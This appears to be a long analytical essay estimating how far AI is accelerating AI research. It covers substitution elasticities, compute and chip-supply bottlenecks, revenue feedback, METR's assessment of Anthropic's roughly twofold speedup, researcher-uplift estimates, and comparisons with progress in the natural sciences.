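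He also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ρ of −0.4 implies that trillions of the best possible AI researchers, given today's chips, would speed up progress only about sixfold. They could stop failing runs early, optimise every part of the software and think of much better ideas. He therefore doubts the ceiling is below tenfold, and is sceptical of even a thirtyfold ceiling. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, but his case here rests mainly on intuition and conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

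### Why taste matters more when chips are scarce

A fixed supply of computing power caps the number of experiments, but better research taste raises the value of each one. If ρ is −0.4, unlimited labour raises throughput 5.7-fold. If the same workers also had the taste of the best researcher in a thousand, which is 3.7 times the median in the AI Futures Model, research effort would rise about 21-fold on the same chips. According to Forethought, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was sixfold, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

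Part of taste is knowing how far to trust a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu's model represents this with a number, *x*, which is 1,000 if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest. A company that sets aside as much computing power for research as for its largest run could then do 1,000 informative experiments instead of one. If an AI could learn as much from runs a ten-thousandth the size, the company could do 10,000.

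Whitfill and Wu assume that *x* stays constant, which means AI is no better than people at extrapolating. If *x* instead rises as models improve, so does the ceiling, and the feedback can continue even when labour and frontier-sized experiments are strict complements. The disagreement about smaller experiments is therefore partly about how much better researchers can become at predicting from them.

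Better choices can't replace all experiments. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, about 700 changes yielded 20 improvements. A researcher with perfect foresight could have found the same improvements in 20 runs, about 35 times fewer. To do better than that, the researcher would have had to think of better changes. Taste in choosing experiments is also harder to improve than coding speed, because the best feedback on it comes from experiments, which the company is short of.

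Recent theory hasn't settled how these effects combine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human researchers but leaves experiment compute to future work.

### An experiment inside a company

An AI company could measure the limit directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would keep a company's habit of giving the most chips to its best team from skewing the results.

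Such a study would be expensive, so they also suggest two cheaper ones. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not settle much. In the earlier table, doubling labour raises throughput by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 40% if it is −0.155. No manager could tell these apart, and a randomised trial that only doubled staff would need an enormous number of teams to do so. The difference is much larger when labour increases a hundredfold, because throughput then rises by a factor of 3.9 or 6.7, respectively. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it might be able to give some teams 100 times as many agents. Using AI labour would therefore make the study more informative as well as cheaper, though the result would apply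 only to agents as good as those in the trial.

The company could also give some teams a better model, with the same number of agents and the same chips, to see how much model quality can make up for scarce experiments. It could also check how many ideas that succeeded in small runs still helped in much larger ones. This would test the main assumption behind the workarounds, that results from small runs hold at larger scale, but only a company with enough chips for near-frontier runs could do it. Teams would also have to keep their findings to themselves until the end, which few companies would want during a race.

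### When AI helps to make the chips

In practice, the supply of computing power grows. OpenAI's capacity increased about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing power for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

The ceiling on throughput rises in proportion to the number of chips. If ρ is −1 and labour is unlimited, throughput is twice the experiment compute, so a company that quadruples its experiment compute every year also quadruples its experiments. That growth is very fast, but its percentage rate stays constant. Chips add to the feedback only if better AI makes their supply grow faster than it otherwise would.

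Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, AI improves chips by doing the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In the second, robots build and run chip factories, producing more chips. The table compares these loops with the software loop. Its last two columns give Forethought's rough guesses at the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself and at how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

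| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold |

The guess for chip design is higher than the one for software because of the historical record. Each doubling of the total resources put into hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of the computation a dollar buys, though human and AI thinking is only one of those resources. For chip production, the argument is that if robots can build factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build about twice as much, and more than that if the robots also improve. Forethought leaves out regulation and conflict, which could slow all three loops.

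The loops that seem most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Suppose each turn of a loop raises the next turn's output by 50%. Output then grows fivefold in a year if a turn takes three months, but only about 14% a year if a turn takes three years. Chip design will also probably be harder to automate than AI research. Much of its knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices, and many of its experiments must be done physically, so an agent can't have its work scored within minutes.

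### Revenue as a source of chips

A better model brings in more money, which a company can use to buy chips without waiting for AI to design them. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already operating. It can be strong for a single company even if AI has little effect on the wider economy.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines when such loops together make growth explosive, meaning faster than exponential. It models a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic loops are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. As in Burtsev's analysis of competing laboratories, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of feedback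 strengths exceeds 1, so loops that would each fade alone can accelerate together.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI capability. If we leave out data and assume that training compute raises capability as much as algorithmic efficiency does, the condition is

*bc*/(1 − *a*) + *cy* + *cye*/(1 − *a*) > 1

where *y* is the elasticity of revenue to capability and *e* is the elasticity of algorithmic improvement to the computing power used in research. The first term is the familiar loop through better AI researchers. The second covers revenue that pays for larger training runs, and the third covers revenue that pays for experiments and agents.

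In the earlier case of weaker feedback, *a* was 0.2, *b* was 0.10 and *c* was 6.5, so the first term is 0.81 and progress fades. Suppose *e* is 0.4 and each additional ECI point raises revenue by 3%. The second term is then about 0.20 and the third about 0.10, so the sum is 1.11. At 2% per point, the sum would still reach 1.

Actual revenue has grown faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year at AI companies, and the best models gain about 14 ECI points a year, so revenue grows roughly 8% per point. But some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more people learned to use existing ones. Investors also fund much of AI companies' spending, so chip purchases depend on expectations as well as sales.

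The formula also assumes that a company can buy more chips without driving up their price. This is reasonable for one small company, but not for all the large ones at once. If the world's factories can make only so many chips, a company that buys more leaves fewer for its competitors, so the revenue loop is weaker for the whole field than for any one company. To speed up the whole field, the money has to pay for better chips or new factories, which take time to develop or build.

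Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulated their model, using values based on recent trends in AI. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output became infinite (a singularity) within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the result suggests that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Six years is also only enough time to build a few generations of chip factories.

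They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is plausible when the bottleneck is human work because, as in METR's simpler model, halving the share of tasks left to people doubles how much research they can support. But taking over more tasks doesn't create more chips for experiments, so the limit set by chips will rise only as fast as companies can buy more or learn to do without them.

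The software loop could therefore reach a limit years before the chip loops are strong enough to raise it. This is one of the scenarios Forethought finds fairly plausible. In it, software progress accelerates quickly, then slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. A slower acceleration, driven by better and more numerous chips, begins later.

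## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI is probably the main reason. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The data included benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

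Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore examine METR's benchmark analysis but have to rely on its judgement about what caused the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of the team disagreed about some points.

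### How fast did Anthropic's models improve?

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

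When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, or about 17 months of progress in a year. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was and favour the lower figure. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's models look relatively worse than they are and favour the higher figure.

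The estimated speedup depends partly on unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR saw these models' benchmark scores but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and that they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The public models alone would leave room for that argument. The result surprised some forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

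Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The errors are too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

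A bigger uncertainty is what the benchmarks measure. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Models have improved less reliably at messier work, so their research judgement may not improve twice as fast even when their AECI scores do. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

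### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that training compute was not the cause, because Anthropic's did not grow unusually fast. Its other reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone makes the company's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. AI must speed up individual researchers by more than that, because they supply only some of the inputs to progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

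Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. At twice the pace, it grows 81-fold. Training compute still contributes a factor of 3, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of progress at the old rate. If efficiency used to grow tenfold a year instead, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and about AI's share of it.

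Next, she assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. So the uplift would have to be between fourfold and ninefold.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows about as fast as before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that the uplift may have reached about tenfold after several months, though she calls this very uncertain.

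A rough calculation shows how uncertain the required increase in research labour is. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, the returns to research are 1, and the faster pace has lasted four months. If algorithms have progressed twice as fast as normal, efficiency is now 1.44 times what it would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace takes 2 × 1.44, or 2.9, times the research effort, and so about 8 times the labour. If algorithms have progressed three times as fast, it takes about 39 times the labour. With returns of 2, these figures fall to about 6 and 19. Tenfold is a reasonable guess within these ranges, but small changes in the assumptions change it a lot.

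A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve much less. If progress grows only with the square root of the number of people working in parallel, Anthropic would have needed a hundred times as many people to match the uplift. Cotra doubts that any number of hires could have matched it.

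### How much did extra chips contribute?

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiment compute may also have grown faster. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the central argument is that an AI company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

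If AI doubles what researchers can do while experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling experiment compute as well, so that researchers can test their additional ideas, would double the rate of progress. On a logarithmic scale, labour would then account for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, gives the result as 44% for AI, 36% for experiment compute and 20% unexplained. The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to the uplift, and doesn't use any figure for how much the company actually had.

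If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's tenfold estimate is too high, because she assumes that experiment compute kept growing as before and labour has to make up the difference. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast would take an uplift of only two to three times, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

The split depends on how much the company adjusted. If labour rises by a factor *K* and experiment compute by *K*^*x*, AI's share of their combined contribution is

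0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45*x*)

This is 55% when *x* is 1 and 100% when *x* is 0. It reaches 80% when *x* is about 0.3, which means Anthropic made less than a third of the adjustment that Tadepalli considers optimal. He finds such a small adjustment implausible after a year, because dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions an AI company makes.

Rising costs could have held the adjustment back. Anthropic can get more compute for experiments by buying chips or by taking them from training and customers, and both options become more expensive the more it uses them. Barlark reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Chips are scarce, so some increase in cost seems likely, and AI's share may well be higher than in his main calculation.

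On the other hand, the formula may give labour too much weight. If Anthropic divides its budget efficiently and salaries are a third of its research spending, the labour weight would be about a third, and AI's share of the total acceleration would fall from 44% to about 27%.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made them more useful, METR can credit AI with the chips' contribution as well as its own, since Anthropic would have lost both without AI. Tadepalli offers this as a charitable explanation of METR's 80% figure. But assessing whether acceleration is self-sustaining means holding computing power constant, so the relevant share is what AI could have contributed without more chips. If that share is 44%, AI alone would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

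This also affects how Anthropic should apply its own safety policy. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches a threshold in the policy when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than compute or other inputs. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold. If Tadepalli's share is right, the overall pace may have doubled while the speedup due to AI alone is still well below a doubling.

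### Why METR saw no bottleneck ahead

METR examined computing power, data and other possible bottlenecks, and found none strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. The evidence for this is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the details. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions.

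One interviewed researcher said the work was now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. That seems to contradict METR, but both can be true if Anthropic can get the chips it needs. Tadepalli makes this argument about experiment compute. A compute limit won't slow a company that can buy enough chips to overcome it, but it would if the company's supply of chips stopped growing. METR's forecast is therefore good news for Anthropic's plans for the coming year, but it is little evidence on whether software improvements could sustain themselves on a fixed number of chips.

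### What the staff report

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask the people who use the models. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median respondent said AI had raised their output fourfold. By the autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models, which she notes is close to her own estimate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because such answers have been unreliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The experiment shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, though tools have improved a great deal since then and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them. METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because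 of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of two hours does that task 24 times as fast, but the chart may be worth very little to the company. The same respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

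Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of a fourfold uplift. Anthropic would have to be equally happy keeping its AI tools or trading them for staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, Greenblatt thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. Few of the people who answered "fourfold" can have had this comparison in mind.

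### Why code output is a poor measure

Records of merged code don't depend on people's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person each day as they did between 2021 and 2024. But coding is only part of research, and more code isn't always more useful. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

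Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert code output into researcher uplift. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In his simplest model,

uplift = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code output and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If coding was half the work, an eightfold increase gives √8, or about 2.8. The result is sensitive to that share. If coding was 30% of the work, the uplift is 1.9, and if it was 70%, the uplift is 4.3.

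The model assumes that AI does not help with the other half of the work, and that coding and other work can partly replace each other. Kwa varied the second assumption and found that the result hardly changed. In the table, σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
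| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers who code much faster will spend the time they save on other things, so only an enormous speedup could explain eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same output. In both cases the uplift is close to 2.8.

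The kind of code they write matters more. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and when Kwa allowed for this, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's experiment with developers, code written with AI was perhaps 1.8 times as long, though the estimate was very imprecise. If the same is true at Anthropic, output has really risen about 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code throughout that period.

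Researchers can also write code that nobody needs. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and reworking all of a project's statistics as a single sanity check. People may also write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's model assumes that they divide their time to maximize research progress, so it would count much of this code as useful.

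His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. In the formula Tadepalli uses, an uplift of 2.8 with unchanged experiment compute would make software progress 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would make it twice as fast. These numbers describe the spring of 2026, so they do not directly contradict Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift in the autumn. But with eight times as much code, a tenfold uplift would also require AI to raise the output of the non-coding half of the work about 12-fold. Unless code output has grown enormously since June, Cotra's estimate implies that AI now helps a great deal with planning experiments, interpreting results or other work that does not appear in the code.

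### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself. Their threshold was a 15% increase in research effort per ECI point. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points. When the returns to research are 1, that gain also makes further progress harder, so the company needs 1% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. The 0.065-point gain must therefore increase research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point.

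They then compared this threshold with the uplift engineers had reported since coding agents appeared. A fourfold uplift over 16 ECI points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. The feedback was therefore a little less than 60% as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, but they saw evidence that the gain per point was rising.

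Their estimate may have been too high, because it treats the reported uplift as a gain in all research effort. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, research effort rises only with the square root of labour. The table repeats the calculation with her tenfold uplift. It also includes a hypothetical gain of 24 points, because Anthropic's models have improved since the 16-point comparison.

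| Labour uplift | ECI points gained | Labour gain per point | Effort gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 times | 16 | 15% | 7% |
| 10 times | 24 | 10% | 5% |

The tenfold uplift meets the threshold only if it applies to all research effort and took no more than 16 points to achieve. METR's findings therefore make self-sustaining acceleration look closer than it did in September, but do not show that it has begun. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency was growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold would be 7% per point, and the original 9% would have exceeded it.

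An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent change. For a given uplift, faster progress on the index means each point contributes less. Suppose the uplift rose from fourfold in March 2026 to tenfold in October. If the models gained 8 points in those seven months, about the recent rate for the best models, the labour gain was 12% per point. If they gained 16 points because the rate of progress had doubled, the labour gain was 6% per point.

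METR's doubling compares only two periods, so it cannot show by itself whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the pace would keep rising even with staff and computing power held constant. Anthropic's staff and computing power grew throughout, and a one-time gain from better tools could also have doubled the pace without causing further increases.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's account of its own research acceleration measures how much work its agents do, which is easier to count than their effect on progress. In August, it counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If agent work were worth as much as human work, this would make OpenAI's research workforce 4.1 times as large. Under Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute unchanged, software progress would then be about 2.2 times as fast, or about 1.5 times as fast with a square-root penalty for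 parallel work.

That range is similar to the estimates for Anthropic, but an agent day probably replaces an engineer's work more often than a research lead's, since the agents do little high-level planning. The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If the same is true at Anthropic, its experiment compute may have grown more slowly than Tadepalli assumes, because some of the new chips went to AI labour.

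### Better choices or more experiments?

A doubled pace on the AECI could come from any of the five channels. Better training data and better algorithms both raise a model's score for a given amount of training compute, so the index cannot separate their effects. Cheaper inference and more capable models both provide more AI labour. METR's findings partly limit how much one channel, infrastructure code, could have contributed. Faster code could have let Anthropic use more compute in its training runs, but METR found no unusual growth in training compute. Faster code could still have contributed by letting researchers run more experiments. METR published no separate figures for the stages of training, and Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

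The interviews mostly suggest that AI lets researchers run more experiments. Barlark reports one researcher saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said that "claudification" let researchers try many more experiments at once. In April, Anthropic similarly described the acceleration from Mythos Preview as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." METR also found that AI cannot yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

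Better judgement may still account for some of the gain. Claude's suggestions for the next step in an investigation improved between November and April, and Anthropic's staff used even newer models in the autumn.

Suppose a team used to run 100 experiments a month and find 10 useful improvements, and now finds 20. It may have run 500 experiments with a success rate of 4%, or the same 100 with a success rate of 20%. In the first case, the team tests many more ideas but a smaller share work, and a shortage of chips would quickly slow it down. In the second, it has become better at choosing what to test. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would have to publish how many experiments its teams run, how much compute each one uses and how often they succeed.

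## Does the feedback break the comparison with the natural sciences?

An AI researcher who can suddenly try ten ideas at once is in much the same position as a biologist with a faster laboratory. If that were the whole story, experience from biology would be a good guide to AI research. The argument that it is a poor guide has four steps:

1. When AI automates one stage of a natural science, another stage becomes the bottleneck.
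2. The scientist who faces the new bottleneck is no better at research than before.
3. In AI research, the results also improve the researcher.
4. A better researcher may be able to clear the new bottleneck, so the lesson from the natural sciences need not carry over.

### Where the bottleneck goes in other sciences

The evidence that bottlenecks move is fairly good. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical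 experiments and data collection.

Checking AI output takes up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also identifies validation as the new bottleneck.

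The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. A longer backlog is also not necessarily bad. A laboratory that can test 100 hypotheses a year may do better with a list of 1,000 than with one of 200, if someone can tell which are promising.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much the physical stages of research matter by modelling what would happen if AI did all the other stages on the same budget. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science. Scientists in those laboratory fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If everything else took no time, they could finish 2.5 times as many projects, so the model's somewhat higher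 figure must depend on its other assumptions. With today's AI, the estimated gains are much smaller, at 1.96-fold in computing and 1.41-fold in chemistry. All of these gains are model estimates, and nobody has observed them.

### Mathematics as a test case

The gap between 16-fold and fourfold arises because mathematicians and programmers don't need a laboratory, not because of feedback. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that the whole research process in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can take place inside a computer. So if AI speeds up AI research more than biology, that alone is not evidence that AI research improves its own researchers.

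AI research falls between mathematics and chemistry. It requires no bench work, but trial runs take time and chips, and Anthropic's model doesn't fully include the cost of equipment. If a team spent 40% of its time waiting for trial runs, its gain would be at most 2.5-fold by the simple calculation, the same limit as for the chemists.

Mathematics also shows where the bottleneck can move when no physical work remains. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that solving such problems is mainly a way to develop mathematical understanding. He thought a solution produced privately with enormous computing power would add almost nothing. *From Grind to Grasp*, which describes both events, treats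 the question as open. A proof helps mathematicians if it gives them methods they can reuse, however much computation went into it. The day after OpenAI's release, a paper used a language model to inspect the computer-checked proof and build another result on it.

An AI company has less need to understand its results, because it can use a training method that works without knowing why, much as people used aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. Understanding matters more when the company has to predict whether the method will still work in a training run a thousand times larger.

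### Tools that improve tools

The natural sciences have feedback too. Physicists' work on X-rays gave biologists a way to determine the shapes of proteins, and those shapes later became AlphaFold's training data. Kohli's *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* describes the history of science as a history of tools that extend perception, with AI as the newest. Economists call a tool of this kind an "invention of a method of invention". Codreanu and colleagues say AI would durably speed up productivity growth if it turned out to be one.

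For decades, engineers have designed new computer chips on computers that run on older ones, which is an especially direct form of feedback. Yet *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of 6% to 7% a year over about 45 years. The paper splits growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each, and it found the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it examined.

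The figures for chips can also support the view that feedback in AI research will not fade in the same way. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 22 times in 45 years, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers, about the same as Forethought's estimate of the returns to hardware research. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find. In reality, better chips gave engineers better tools, but companies still had to hire and train more engineers, which was slow.

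Chips add to the research workforce when they run AI systems that can do research. Bloom and colleagues' evidence shows that feedback through tools was too weak to sustain progress without more people, but it is of little help in predicting what happens when a tool can do the researcher's job. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries alone do not keep growth going, so any self-sustaining acceleration in AI has to come from the additional feedback through more capable models.

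The case for acceleration is weaker for software than for chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists estimated returns to research of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for general problem solvers. Three of the four are close to 1, the threshold for acceleration.

### Better models for every science

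The claim that a natural scientist is no better at research than before fits AlphaFold better than it fits language models. AI companies sell general models, which scientists in every field can use to choose questions as well as to analyse data. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but when they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked for help refining it.

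If the suggestions are good, a chemist who follows them will run better experiments and be more likely to overcome the new bottleneck, which would weaken the contrast with AI research. It could also raise the three- to fourfold estimate for laboratory sciences, since Anthropic's model doesn't fully account for the quality of hypotheses. If better suggestions doubled the share of experiments that led to discoveries, the same physical work would produce twice as many discoveries.

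There is little evidence that this is happening yet. According to Radar Digital, generating ideas and hypotheses made up only 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested how well AI agents explain scientific observations. Access to written scientific guidance made two models faster but didn't consistently improve their hypotheses. The most accurate agent scored 22.7 points below a reference answer on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported more insights from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions.

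Even if language models make chemists much better at research, AI companies will still set the pace at which those models improve. A chemist who makes twice as many discoveries this year won't get the next model any sooner, but an AI researcher might. There are exceptions, such as a new material for transistors, but a discovery of that kind takes years to reach a factory. Mathematicians may be a more important exception, because AI companies can use computer-checked proofs to train their next models.

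### Does the researcher have to get better?

Perhaps only gains in researcher quality can break the comparison with the natural sciences. Faster code and cheaper experiments help an AI researcher the way a better microscope helps a biologist. They allow more observations, but someone still has to decide what to observe.

An example shows why quality matters. Suppose a company has to complete five projects, one after another, to build its next model, and each project takes four weeks of coding and six weeks of experiments. Each new model halves the coding time. But ideas get harder to find, so each model takes 25% more projects than the one before.

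| Model | Only coding gets faster | Each model also cuts the experiments per project by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Second | 50 weeks | 43 weeks |
| Third | 55 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Fourth | 63 weeks | 35 weeks |

When only coding gets faster, experiments become the bottleneck and progress soon slows, as the lesson from the natural sciences would suggest. At the second company, better choices also reduce the number of experiments, so the time between models shrinks. It eventually levels off at 30 weeks, because the 20% reduction in experiments per project only just offsets the 25% increase in projects.

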